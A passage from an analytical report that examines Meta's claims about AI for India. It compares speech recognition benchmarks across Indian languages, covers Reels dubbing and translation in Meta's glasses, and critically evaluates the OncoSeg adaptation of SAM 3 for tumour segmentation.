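For speech, Meta's main contribution is Omnilingual ASR. Its paper reports only average error rates for groups of languages, with no separate figure for Hindi. Hindi is in the group with over 50 hours of transcribed training speech, where 3.1% of characters were wrong on average. Kashmiri and Bodo, which are also scheduled languages, are in the group with under 10 hours, where the average was 18.0%. Santali and Sanskrit are not on the list of supported languages. The 22 languages tested from the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil and Malayalam, averaged 7.3%, and 18 of them were at 10% or below.

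Keren and colleagues describe VAANI as a project "of particular note", but they list neither it nor IndicVoices among the open datasets used for training. IndicVoices alone would have provided more than 50 hours each for at least half of the scheduled languages. Meta's internal and licensed recordings may have included other natural Indian speech, but the omission could still help explain how the model performed on phone calls.

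Other developers' speech models also do worse on small languages than on large ones. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) introduces another Indian speech model and compares it with systems from Google, Sarvam and AI4Bharat, the IIT Madras research group behind IndicVoices. On Hindi, all four systems got between 13.8% and 14.5% of words wrong. On Konkani, spoken around Goa, they got between 53.5% and 80.9% wrong, although the Konkani test had only 11 minutes of audio.

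### The phone-call test

The fullest independent comparison that includes Meta's models is *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. The speakers came through Josh Talks, an Indian media platform with a large following outside the big cities. They talked in pairs about everyday topics, many using cheap phones on poor connections. The researchers then selected recordings from 139 regional clusters in proportion to population.

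The measure is word error rate (WER), which has the same formula as character error rate but counts words instead of characters. A single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, so WER is usually much higher than character error rate for the same transcript. WER also tends to be higher in languages with long words, such as Malayalam, so comparing systems on the same language is safer than comparing scores across languages.

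Bhogale and colleagues also allowed for variations in spelling. Their reference transcript lists the acceptable forms at each position in a sentence, and a program scores the model against the combination that gives the fewest errors. For example, "login" and "log in" can both count as correct.

The table shows a selection of the scores, with a simple average over all 15 languages. IndicConformer is AI4Bharat's open model.

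| Language | Omnilingual ASR (7B) | IndicConformer | Sarvam Audio | Google Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.7% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Urdu | 16.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| Bengali | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 44.9% |
| Tamil | 43.1% | 19.9% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Malayalam | 52.0% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 97.0% |
| Odia | 72.6% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 20.9% | 72.5% |
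| Bhojpuri | 31.4% | 35.4% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 26.3% | 31.6% | 17.6% | 17.2% | 45.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 35.7% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 16.4% | 65.0% |

The paper mentions a WER of 20% as a common rule of thumb for practical use. Meta's larger model met it only in Hindi and Urdu, compared with nine languages for IndicConformer and 13 for Sarvam Audio. The paper puts Meta's models in its lowest tier, "inadequate systems", which it says need substantial retraining before broad deployment. Meta comfortably beat GPT-4o Transcribe, an older OpenAI model, in 14 of the 15 languages and was level with it in Odia.

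Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which tens of millions of people speak, are the exceptions to IndicConformer's lead. IndicConformer supports only scheduled languages, and these two are not scheduled. Meta had the best open model in the test for both, but the closed models from Sarvam and Google did better.

This test is independent of Meta but not of Meta's rivals. The lead author is at IIT Madras, AI4Bharat's home, and IndicConformer generated the first drafts of the reference transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. Native speakers checked the drafts in several rounds, but the transcripts could still reflect some of the model's tendencies. That can't explain the overall result, because versions of OpenAI's Whisper generated the drafts in the other 11 languages, and IndicConformer still beat Meta's model in nine of them. The paper doesn't specify whether the test used the more accurate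 Omnilingual models that Meta released in December 2025.

The results of a smaller test were broadly similar. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) compared eight systems on clinical speech in English, Hindi and Kannada. On the English recordings, an Omnilingual model got 59% of words wrong and left out almost a third of them. Sarvam's system got 34% wrong and Google's Gemini 14%.

### From clean readings to clinics and villages

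These scores look much worse than the ones in Meta's paper, partly because the measures differ. Meta's model gets an average of 7.3% of characters wrong in Dravidian languages. If those errors fell at random, about 45% of eight-letter words would contain at least one. The rest of the difference has to do with the recordings.

FLEURS, a widely used test that figured in Meta's comparisons with Whisper, consists of sentences read aloud. People reading aloud finish their sentences, speak at an even pace and say only what is on the page, while people on the phone trail off, interrupt and answer in one word, which gives a model little context to guess from. FLEURS has also been public for years, so developers can tune their models to it, deliberately or not. Bhogale and colleagues found that strong FLEURS scores often failed to carry over to their recordings of phone calls. They keep most of those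 recordings private so that developers can't tune models to them.

Meta did check how noise affects its models' accuracy. Keren and colleagues sorted their test recordings by estimated background noise. Outside the noisiest 1%, the largest LLM-ASR model's average character error rate stayed at or below 10% for languages at every level of training data. But the recordings came from the same collections as the training data, and a call from a village differs from a reading in a quiet room in more than noise.

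A second benchmark from IIT Madras, with co-authors from Sarvam, separates some of these effects. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested no Meta model but covered all 22 scheduled languages. The team recorded 5,099 people in 356 districts and added 56 hours of audio from internet videos. The best systems got roughly 10–15% of words wrong on the field recordings and 27–34% on the videos. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rates were 36% on the field recordings and 89% on the videos. The team had picked the video clips for difficulty, partly by selecting ones on which three other models disagreed, so the video results reflect hard audio rather than typical videos.

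The style of speech made a large difference even in the field recordings. Gemini 3 Pro got 22% of words wrong when people read aloud and almost 39% when they talked to each other. Its error rate was also more than five percentage points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates, which matters because companies promote the technology as a way to reach people who can't read. The accuracy of IndicConformer, the best performer overall, barely varied with the speaker's age or sex, or between towns and villages.

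Where people lived within a state could matter much more. IndicConformer's WER was 18% in Hassan, in southern Karnataka, and 55% in Koppal, in the north of the same state. The study suggests that contact with Urdu and Marathi may have shaped northern Kannada dialects. In the phone-call test, error rates were also high, at 55–65%, for Chhattisgarhi-speaking migrants in Tamil Nadu. A single score for Kannada or Chhattisgarhi obscures these differences, and Meta's averages over hundreds of languages obscure even more.

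Rankings also change with the subject and the language. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026), Google's speech-to-text service was the best of the systems tested on Hindi farm recordings, with 16.2% of words wrong, but it got 70.7% wrong in Odia, compared with 35.8% for Sarvam. So Meta is not the only global company whose speech recognition does poorly in Odia. Anyone planning a farm helpline should test systems on calls from the district it will serve.

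### The Indian public effort and Meta's place in it

The Indian government already has a large programme, Bhashini, that promotes translation and speech technology in Indian languages, and it supported *Vimarsha*. AI4Bharat's open IndicConformer comes from the same project as the IndicVoices recordings. *RESPIN-S1.0* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 10,000 hours of read speech in nine languages, including Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili. It covers at least 38 dialects and concentrates on farming and finance, with sentences written by people who speak the dialects. For speech translation, Sankar, Jain and colleagues assembled over 44,000 hours of material for 14 Indian languages in *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems*.

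In September 2026, AI4Bharat and IIT Madras released four more models, which recognise speech, generate speech, translate, and read text from images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). The American chipmaker NVIDIA was a partner, and Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) described the models as open.

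For Hindi, Tamil or Odia, then, a developer who wants an open speech recogniser has little reason to start with Meta's. Omnilingual ASR is more valuable for languages outside India's 22 officially recognised languages, such as Tulu, Kurukh, Garhwali, Adilabad Gondi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. Meta's newer Muse Voice Transcribe has native support for only five Indian languages, according to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026).

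Meta's older research has probably helped Indian speech technology more than the AIKosh files have so far. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of open speech recognisers for Indian languages, includes systems based on Meta's wav2vec 2.0. The *Voice of India* team used Meta's MMS to help remove recordings in the wrong language.

The same study includes a version of OpenAI's Whisper fine-tuned on VAANI recordings. In the farm test, a system called Vaani, apparently from the same project, came within half a percentage point of Google on Hindi, while the standard Whisper made more errors in Odia than there were words spoken. An Indian team could likewise fine-tune Omnilingual ASR on IndicVoices or VAANI. Fine-tuning helped so much in Meta's own experiments that the models could probably do much better on the phone calls with Indian data.

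## Automatic translation of Reels and live translation in glasses

When Wang spoke in February 2026, Meta could already dub Reels into six Indian languages, using a copy of the speaker's own voice and altering their lip movements to match. Dubbing starts with transcribing the original speech, and the later steps can add their own mistakes. Meta has published one large figure for how many people watch the dubbed Reels, but it covers the whole world and doesn't measure quality. The translating glasses Wang described are further behind. By late 2026, Meta's glasses handled 20 languages, and Hindi was the only Indian language among them.

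### Languages and dates

Meta opened the dubbing tool to creators on 19 August 2025, initially for translation between English and Spanish, and added Hindi and Portuguese on 9 October (Meta, 2025). The company promised five more Indian languages at an Instagram event in Mumbai in November and released them on 16 January 2026, five weeks before Wang's speech, according to Meta's *Instagram Empowers Creators to Go Global with Local Voice Translations and Fonts* (2025).

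| Date | Languages added | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | English, Spanish | Facebook and Instagram |
| 9 October 2025 | Hindi, Portuguese | Facebook and Instagram |
| 16 January 2026 | Bengali, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu | Facebook and Instagram |
| 4 June 2026 (announced as coming soon) | Arabic, French, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | Facebook |
| 14 July 2026 | French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean | Instagram |

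The July batch was still the latest in Meta's log in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations*, noted that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, put the total at 14 languages while Meta put it at 18. Both totals are consistent with the dates above. Instagram had the first nine languages plus five more, which makes 14. Facebook had the same nine plus its own batch of five, and only French was in both batches, so the two apps together had 18.

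The tool's six Indian languages are all among the ten for which Meta gave India datasets through AIKosh, which leaves out Gujarati, Malayalam, Odia and Punjabi. In the rest of the Global South, Spanish and Portuguese cover most of Latin America, and the June batch was mainly for South-East Asia and the Arab world. The list includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, not even Hausa, which Omnilingual ASR already transcribes. Meta promoted the first four languages as a way into some of its largest markets for Reels. The later choices look similar, since most also have very large audiences. Choosing languages by audience size would leave small ones until late.

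### What creators and viewers control

The tool is free for anyone with a public Instagram account and for Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers, in countries where Meta AI is available. Before publishing a reel, the creator switches on "Translate voices with Meta AI", picks the target languages and chooses whether to add lip synchronisation. Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages* describes an optional preview that lets the creator review the dubbed versions, then publish or discard them. The original reel stays up either way, and the creator can remove a translation later.

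Wang's remark that creators use the tool to translate Reels automatically is accurate but incomplete. A Tamil speaker gets a Tamil version only if the creator has turned on translation and included Tamil.

Viewers get the dubbed version in their preferred language unless they turn translation off, for all languages or particular ones, in a reel's settings menu. Every dubbed reel is labeled "Translated with Meta AI". According to News.at's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026), an Austrian news agency report on the arrival of German dubbing, the label appears under the account name, and tapping it brings back the original.

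Creators who run a Facebook Page can also upload up to 20 of their own dubbed audio tracks per reel. This suits creators who already pay human translators and voice actors, or who don't trust the automatic translation.

### From speech to dubbed video

Automatic dubbing systems generally work in four steps. The first is speech recognition, which for dubbing must also record when each phrase starts and ends. Music and noise interfere with recognition, so many systems try to separate the voice from other sounds beforehand.

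A model then translates the text. A dubbed sentence also has to fit the time the speaker took to say the original. If the Tamil version of an English sentence is much longer, the system has to find a shorter wording or speed up the voice.

The third step is to generate the translated speech in a voice like the speaker's. One common method uses two models. The first converts a sample of the voice into a list of numbers that describes its pitch and timbre but not the words. The second generates speech from that list and the translated text. Developers train this second model on many speakers, so it learns to treat voice and words separately and can combine a voice with a language its owner has never spoken. The model has to estimate how the speaker would make sounds that are missing from the sample. An English sample contains no example of the Tamil consonant often spelled "zh", so the model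 bases that sound on other people's speech.

Finally, a lip-synchronisation model redraws the area around the mouth, frame by frame, to fit the new soundtrack. Developers can train such a model on ordinary videos of people talking. They hide the mouth, give the model the sound and the rest of the face, and adjust its weights until the mouth it draws resembles the real one. Viewers quickly notice some mistakes, such as open lips during a "p", "b" or "m", which speakers pronounce by closing their lips.

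Meta has disclosed much less about its own system. It says in its announcements that the tool copies the sound and tone of the creator's voice and matches the mouth movements to the new audio, but it doesn't name the models involved, which may or may not include Omnilingual ASR. The system may also skip some of the four steps, since a model can translate speech without first producing a full transcript.

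Meta advises creators to face the camera, speak clearly, keep their mouths uncovered and limit music and background noise. On Facebook, the translation tool can handle two speakers if they don't talk over each other. On Instagram, it could handle only one in October 2025, though Instagram said support for several was coming soon. These conditions are easier to meet when talking to a phone in a bedroom than at a street market or a wedding.

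### An illustration of how errors accumulate

Suppose that recognition keeps the meaning of 95% of sentences and that translation keeps the meaning of 90% of the sentences it receives intact. These are invented figures and not measurements of Meta's tool. If the errors are independent, the share of sentences that survive both steps is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or about 86%. One sentence in seven goes wrong, although neither step fails more than one time in ten.

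The errors may not be independent, because a mumbled sentence full of slang is likely to cause trouble at both steps. The overlap makes little difference here, though. The share of sentences that come through both steps correctly ranges from 85%, if the recogniser and translator never fail on the same sentence, to 90%, if the translator would have failed on every sentence the recogniser gets wrong.

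The length of the reel matters more. The chance that all the sentences in a six-sentence reel come through intact is 0.855<sup>6</sup>, or about 39%. Translating through English, as many systems do between two other languages such as Marathi and Tamil, would add a third step and reduce the share of intact sentences. If each of the two translations keeps 90% of sentences intact, only 77% come through all three steps. Meta hasn't said whether its tool translates through English.

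An average also gives every error the same weight. If a recogniser misses the short Hindi word "nahin" ("not") in a reel about medicines, viewers of the dubbed version may hear advice to do what the speaker warned against.

### Quality, reach and income

Journalists have judged the quality mostly by watching and listening. Hutchinson wrote that results will vary and that the lip synchronisation can look "a little off" even when the gist comes across. News.at found the results startlingly realistic in places but said they can also be disconcerting. Neither wrote specifically about Indian languages, and Meta's announcements contain no accuracy figures for any language.

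In the phone-call test, Omnilingual ASR made about three times as many errors in Tamil as in Hindi, which roughly indicates which languages Reels translation may handle less well. Error rates on Reels could be far lower, because people speak more clearly to a camera than on a bad phone line and Meta may use a different recogniser. But the tool is unlikely to work equally well in all six Indian languages.

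In June 2026, Meta's *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook* reported that over half a billion Facebook users watch AI-translated videos each week. This figure is weekly and worldwide, unlike the similar one for India in Wang's speech. Meta didn't break it down by country or explain how long someone has to watch to be counted. It also includes people who never asked for a dubbed version, because Facebook shows it by default. The figure does show that dubbing has grown from a trial into a mass product.

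Meta has published less about what creators gain. Instagram reported "early success" among the first users but gave no figures. Each creator can see views by language, so Meta evidently has the data to show how many extra viewers a Kannada creator gets from Hindi dubbing, but its announcements include no such results for India and no earnings figures. More views don't necessarily bring much more money. A creator who relies on sponsorship from shops in Bengaluru gains little from an audience in Brazil, while one who teaches mathematics might gain a great deal from viewers in other Indian states.

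### Mistranslation, consent and moderation

Meta's main safeguard against mistranslation is the preview, but a creator who needs dubbing into Bengali usually can't understand Bengali. They can check the voice and lip movements, but not the words. Most viewers of the dubbed version can't check the words either, since switching back to the original helps only those who know its language. Viewers reading subtitles know they are reading a translation, whereas a dub in the speaker's own voice, with matching lips, makes a translation error look like something the speaker said.

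A lot therefore depends on the label. It is probably enough for a viewer who knows where to look, and Meta deserves some credit for applying it to every translated reel. But the label is part of the app, not the audio, so a screen recording forwarded on WhatsApp could easily lose it.

Creators who film only themselves consent by switching the tool on, but consent is less straightforward when a second person appears. If a creator interviews a shopkeeper and turns on translation, Facebook's tool can copy the shopkeeper's voice as well. According to its announcements, Meta leaves the choice to whoever posts the reel, and the announcements mention no step at which the other speaker agrees. The same gap could matter when someone other than the politician uploads a clip of a politician.

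News.at raised the wider concern that dubbing could give political and activist messages a reach and influence that was previously unthinkable. In India, it could help a local campaigner reach voters in other states without paying for translators, but it could also help someone spread a rumour about a religious minority to those states. Moderators would need to judge the message in every language it is dubbed into, and decide who is responsible if the offensive part came from the translation. Meta's launch announcements cover labels and user controls but not moderation.

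### Live translation in Meta's glasses

When Wang forecast voice-to-voice translation for "every spoken language on Earth" within a few years, Meta already sold glasses that did this for a few languages. In April 2025, Meta's *Future’s So Bright* announced live translation for English, French, Italian and Spanish in all the markets where the company sold its Ray-Ban glasses. Slator's *Meta Glasses Language AI Features* reported that German and Portuguese followed that September, so the glasses translated six languages at the time of the speech, all European in origin.

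Meta released Hindi on 10 March 2026, three weeks after the speech, to people in a trial programme called Early Access. General release began in the week of 29 June, when Hindi was one of 14 new languages that brought the total to 20, according to Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026). The others included Arabic, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Tamil, Bengali or the other Indian languages that Meta dubs on Reels.

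Meta's *How to use live translation on AI glasses* explains how a session works. The wearer selects each person's language in the phone app and starts the session. When the other person talks, the wearer hears a translation through speakers in the frame. The wearer's own words appear as translated text on the phone, which the other person can read or play aloud by tapping an icon. Depending on a phone screen is awkward for someone who can't read, though the audio option helps.

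The six languages supported earlier work offline once downloaded, but Hindi needs Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. This makes Hindi translation less useful in villages with poor coverage, where a visiting doctor or official might need it most. Meta's cheapest new glasses started at $299 in June 2026. A more expensive model, Meta Ray-Ban Display, shows the translation as captions inside the lens. Meta's help page lists only four languages for that model, and Hindi is not among them, although Meta has advertised elsewhere that it translates 20.

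At the same summit, the Indian company Sarvam AI showed something closer to what Wang described. Prime Minister Modi demonstrated its Kaze glasses, which are supposed to translate speech in 12 Indian languages offline, according to *Impact, Development, and Deployment* from the policy institute ORF America, which cautioned that details were still being confirmed. If the glasses perform as described, they cover many more Indian languages than Meta's do and would work in places without mobile coverage.

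### Why live speech is harder than a finished recording

A dubbing system has the whole reel before it starts, so it can use the end of a sentence to help translate the beginning, and it can take several minutes to process a 30-second clip. A live translation system has to start before the speaker has finished, or the listener has to wait.

Live translation between Hindi and English is particularly difficult because the two languages order words differently. "Maine kal bhai ko paise nahin diye" means "I didn't give my brother the money yesterday", but word for word it is "I yesterday brother to money not gave". The English translation needs "didn't give" near the start, but the Hindi speaker says it last. The system can wait for it, which slows the conversation, or guess that the brother got the money and then have to correct the translation.

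Even transcription involves this trade-off. IANS reported that when Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, its live speech recogniser, in September 2026, the company said the model transcribes more accurately the longer it waits. The model therefore waits longer for difficult words. A translator has to wait for the meaning as well as the sound, so its delays will tend to be longer.

Live translation in glasses also has to cope with noisier surroundings than translation of reels. A creator can record in a quiet room and film again if something goes wrong, but glasses pick up traffic, other conversations and two people interrupting each other, and nobody reviews the translation before the listener hears it. Users must also choose one language per person in advance, which doesn't suit the many Indians who mix Hindi and English. Unlike someone watching a reel, though, a puzzled listener can ask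 the speaker to repeat something.

Meta's competitors face the same problem. Schenck tried Google's new glasses in November 2026 and praised their translation, but wouldn't use them to hold a conversation (Schenck, 2026, *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*).

Meta's glasses went from four languages to 20 in about 14 months, and speech technology is improving quickly, so Wang's timeline of a few years may well be enough for most of India's large languages. Covering "every spoken language" would be harder, because most languages lack the plentiful recordings and text that exist for those 20. For languages with no agreed spelling, a translation system would probably have to go directly from speech to speech, and somebody would still have to record enough of the language for a model to learn to speak it.

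## Image segmentation for cancer treatment and crops

Wang gave two examples of image analysis in India, OncoSeg and AgriPoint, and said both used SAM 3, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures. OncoSeg is a research project with published test results, which range from fairly good on breast ultrasound to poor on several cancers deeper in the body. Its developers haven't measured whether it saves doctors time, and they describe it as a research tool not cleared for clinical use. There seems to be no public evidence about AgriPoint's work beyond Wang's speech.

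### Why radiotherapy needs outlines

Radiotherapy has to deliver a high dose of radiation to a tumour and as little as possible to the healthy organs around it. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body. Before treatment, a doctor goes through the stack and outlines the tumour and the "organs at risk", which are those the beams might damage, such as the spinal cord or the salivary glands. Planning software uses the outlines to calculate the angles and strengths of the beams.

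If the tumour's outline is too small, part of the cancer gets too little radiation, and if it is too large, healthy tissue gets too much. *Onco-Seg* (Makani, Agrawal and Agrawal, 2026) notes that doctors still do most of this outlining by hand and that experts often disagree about where a boundary lies. A program that drew good outlines quickly would therefore be useful anywhere, especially in a country with few specialists per patient.

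### How SAM 3 finds a concept

With the first two versions of SAM (Segment Anything Model), a user clicked on an object or drew a box around it, and the model outlined that one object. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, can also take a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outline everything in the picture that matches.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works. One encoder turns the picture into numbers and another does the same for the phrase. A third component combines the two to highlight the parts of the picture relevant to the phrase. Each of the model's 200 slots then proposes a box and an outline for a possible object, with a score for how well the object fits the phrase.

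A slot that concentrates on one small region is badly placed to judge whether the object is in the picture at all. SAM 3 therefore makes that judgement once, from the whole image, and multiplies:

p(slot matches phrase) = p(slot matches phrase | object is present) × p(object is present)

Suppose the model gives a 0.2 probability that a slice of a scan contains a tumour, and one slot has a match score of 0.9 if it does. The final score is their product, 0.18, which is well below the paper's cut-off of 0.5, so the model outlines nothing. This helps with scans because many slices contain no tumour. But if the score for the whole image is wrongly low, it can suppress every correct outline in that image.

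Users can show the model an example instead of naming the concept. A box around one dog makes it look for all the dogs, and a box marked as negative makes it leave out similar objects. In video, a tracker follows each object from frame to frame. Medical researchers can use the tracker on a scan by treating the slices as frames.

On the paper's main benchmark, which consists mainly of ordinary photographs, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier system. Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 generalises poorly to medical terms without further training but adapts quickly. On a collection of specialised image sets, ten examples raised its average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, from 15.2 to 36.5 out of 100.

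### The "billions of natural images"

Wang said that Meta had trained SAM 3 on "billions of natural images". This is accurate for the first stage of training, in which the encoders learned to connect pictures with words from 5.4 billion pairs of images and text. Those pairs contain no outlines of objects.

The model learned to outline concepts from far fewer images. Carion and colleagues list 5.2 million with high-quality outlines, 9.3 million from existing collections, and 39.4 million that AI labelled without human involvement. The total is about 54 million, or one for every hundred captioned pairs, although the team also used video frames and images from earlier versions of SAM.

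"Natural" here means ordinary photographs, as opposed to scans or microscope slides. The word fits nearly all the data, though the existing collections include a few medical sets. OncoSeg's project page, *Adapting SAM3 for Medical Image Segmentation*, describes SAM 3 in the same words as Wang, so his phrase may have come from there.

### How the team adapted SAM 3

Two of OncoSeg's three developers work at Ashoka University's Koita Centre for Digital Health, which supported the project, and the third works at the company Teleradsol. The developers thank Meta for releasing SAM 3's weights.

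OncoSeg was trained on 35 public datasets with 98,154 cases. The datasets cover eight types of imaging: CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-ray, combined PET and CT, endoscopy, close-up photographs of skin, and a form of microscopy. About 71% of the cases are multi-organ CT scans or chest X-rays, and only 1,410 come from the three brain-tumour datasets.

Ordinary fine-tuning could change all of SAM 3's 848 million weights. The team instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

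W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. The saving comes from choosing a small r, which was 16 for OncoSeg. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B and A together hold only 32,000. The drawback is that BA can express only a limited range of corrections, which may not be enough when the new images look as different from photographs as CT scans do.

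In all, the team trained about 42 million weights, or 5% of the model, on four rented RTX 4090 graphics cards, which are sold mainly for gaming. Training SAM 3 from scratch would have been far beyond a group of this size, so OncoSeg shows what outsiders can do with open weights.

The team also had to adapt medical images to a model designed for colour photographs. SAM 3 takes three channels, for red, green and blue, but the brain-tumour datasets contain four kinds of MRI image for each patient, so the team left one out. For CT, the team rescaled a brightness range of 2,000 units, from air to dense bone, to a scale from 0 to 1. A tumour and the organ around it may differ by only a few dozen units, or about 2% of that scale, which is why radiologists usually narrow the range before looking for tumours. The wide range could be one reason for OncoSeg's weak results on abdominal CT, although the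 preprint doesn't test this.

### The Dice score

Makani and colleagues report their results mainly as Dice scores, which measure how far a predicted outline overlaps the correct one. If A is the set of pixels in the correct outline and B the set in the prediction, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels, the model marks 90, and 80 of those are in the tumour. The score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 0.84. A perfect outline scores 1 and one that misses the tumour completely scores 0.

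A model can get a high Dice score and still make a serious mistake. If a patient has one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 20, a model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,020 + 1,000), or 0.99. Averaging over patients can also hide a missed tumour. If nine patients score 0.90 and the model misses the tenth patient's tumour entirely, the average is 0.81, the same as if all ten had usable outlines scoring 0.81. A fuller evaluation would also count missed tumours and false alarms, but the preprint reports only Dice and a closely related measure of overlap.

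### OncoSeg's results

The preprint gives an average Dice score and a spread for each of 12 test sets. The spread, presumably a standard deviation, indicates how much the score varies between images or patients.

| Target | Imaging | Average Dice | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Ultrasound | 0.752 | 0.24 |
| Bowel polyps (two sets, identical scores) | Endoscopy | 0.714 | 0.32 |
| Skin lesions | Skin photographs | 0.680 | 0.28 |
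| Liver (LiTS) | CT | 0.641 | 0.12 |
| Liver (3D-IRCADb) | CT | 0.621 | 0.10 |
| Prostate | MRI | 0.495 | 0.15 |
| Colon cancer | CT | 0.330 | 0.32 |
| 13 organs | CT | 0.303 | 0.10 |
| Lung nodules | CT | 0.264 | 0.15 |
| Pancreas | CT | 0.239 | 0.32 |
| Active tumours across the body | PET and CT | 0.215 | 0.15 |

Colour pictures of skin and bowel, which most resemble SAM 3's original training images, are near the top of the table, and most of the CT tasks are near the bottom. For the pancreas, an average of 0.239 with a spread of 0.32 means that many scores were close to zero while a few were good. The lung nodules had a median diameter of 6 millimetres, and the team says performance drops below 10 millimetres. This is unfortunate because small tumours are the ones a tired doctor is most likely to overlook.

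On breast ultrasound, which had the best overall result, scores averaged 0.807 for benign tumours but only 0.638 for malignant ones. Makani and colleagues attribute the gap to the irregular, spiky edges of malignant tumours, which experts also find hard to agree on.

Wang mentioned brain tumours in his speech. They are not among the 12 tests, but the preprint gives scores from a validation set during training. For gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, OncoSeg scored 0.85 on the whole affected area, 0.42 on the part that lights up with contrast dye, and 0.38 on the tumour core. The preprint attributes the lower scores to smaller size and calls the core the smallest region. But it also defines the core as including the part that lights up, so the core can't be smaller than that part, and size can't explain the lowest score.

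The liver figures are puzzling too. According to *A Short Review and Evaluation of SAM2's Performance* (2024), programs usually score over 0.9 on a healthy liver, because it is large and has a fairly consistent shape. The preprint reports 0.641 for OncoSeg and about 0.70 for nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures and trains a separate network for each task. Both scores would be low for a whole liver, so one or both may refer to liver tumours. If OncoSeg's score is for the whole liver, it is a poor result.

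The 0.70 comes from earlier work; the team did not run nnU-Net or any other system on its own test images. It also didn't test SAM 3 without the medical training, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped. The preprint says that OncoSeg matches specialised colonoscopy models on polyps, but gives no scores for them.

There are two further reasons for caution. The preprint lists LiTS, the skin set and one of the polyp sets as both training data and tests, but doesn't explain how the team kept training and test images apart. The identical scores on the two polyp sets also suggest that they contain the same images, in which case there were only 11 different tests.

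The other reason concerns the prompts, or hints, that the model gets. During training, the team's software generated prompts from the correct outlines, and the preprint doesn't specify the prompts used in the 12 tests. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026), a comparison of fine-tuning methods, describes using boxes drawn from the correct outlines as common practice in this kind of test. Such a box shows where the tumour is and how big it is, so the model only has to trace its edge. A doctor can draw a box only around a tumour that he or she has already noticed.

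### Seconds or hours

Wang said that OncoSeg can help specialists do in seconds what takes hours by hand. The preprint describes two ways of using it. In the first, a radiologist clicks on a suspected tumour and gets its outline, diameter and volume in under half a second. In the second, software automatically outlines more than 30 organs at risk after a scan, which takes two to five minutes.

Wang compared the hours it takes to outline a full set of organs by hand with the seconds it takes to produce a single outline automatically. The hours come from the project page, where Onco-Seg says, without giving a source, that radiation oncologists spend two to four hours per patient outlining more than 30 organs. The same page puts the manual time for a single liver at several minutes. A fair comparison is several minutes against under a second for one organ, or hours against a few minutes for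 the full set. Both savings would be impressive if the outlines were good enough to use.

How much time doctors save depends on how good the outlines are, because somebody has to check every one and redraw the bad ones. The preprint requires this review before any clinical use. The project page claims "80-90% time savings" in radiotherapy, which would leave 12 to 48 minutes of work per patient, based on the page's own estimate of the manual time. The preprint doesn't repeat that figure, and says only that the gains depend on accuracy and on how well the software fits into a clinic's routine. The team didn't time any clinicians, with or without OncoSeg.

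The test closest to the full radiotherapy task covers 13 organs, and OncoSeg averaged 0.303 on it. At that level, a doctor might well find it quicker to redraw the outlines than to correct them. The proposed radiotherapy system might do better because it would combine OncoSeg with an atlas, a reference set of anatomy with the organs already outlined, but the preprint includes no results for the combination.

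The project page also calls scores above 0.65 "suitable for clinical decision support". If a predicted outline is the same size as the tumour, a Dice score of 0.65 means 35% of the tumour lies outside the outline. Such an outline may be acceptable for pointing a radiologist to a suspicious area, but it would be dangerous as a radiotherapy target without correction.

The team released its software as an add-on for napari, a free image viewer. A user clicks on a tumour in one slice, and the program uses the centre of the resulting outline as its click on the other slices. This lets the user outline a whole tumour with one click, but it could fail where a tumour splits in two or curves around a vessel, because the centre may then fall on healthy tissue. The add-on doesn't yet accept text prompts, SAM 3's main new feature, but the project page shows a separate viewer in which a user types "tumor".

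All the training and test images come from public collections, and the preprint reports no tests on patients at an Indian hospital and no use in patient care. It warns that the patients in its data may not represent every population and recommends checking the model on local scans first. A heading on the project page reads "Clinical Deployment Ready", but the preprint says clinical use would first require ethical approval, studies on new patients and possibly clearance from American or European regulators, without mentioning Indian ones.

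### Other medical versions of SAM 3

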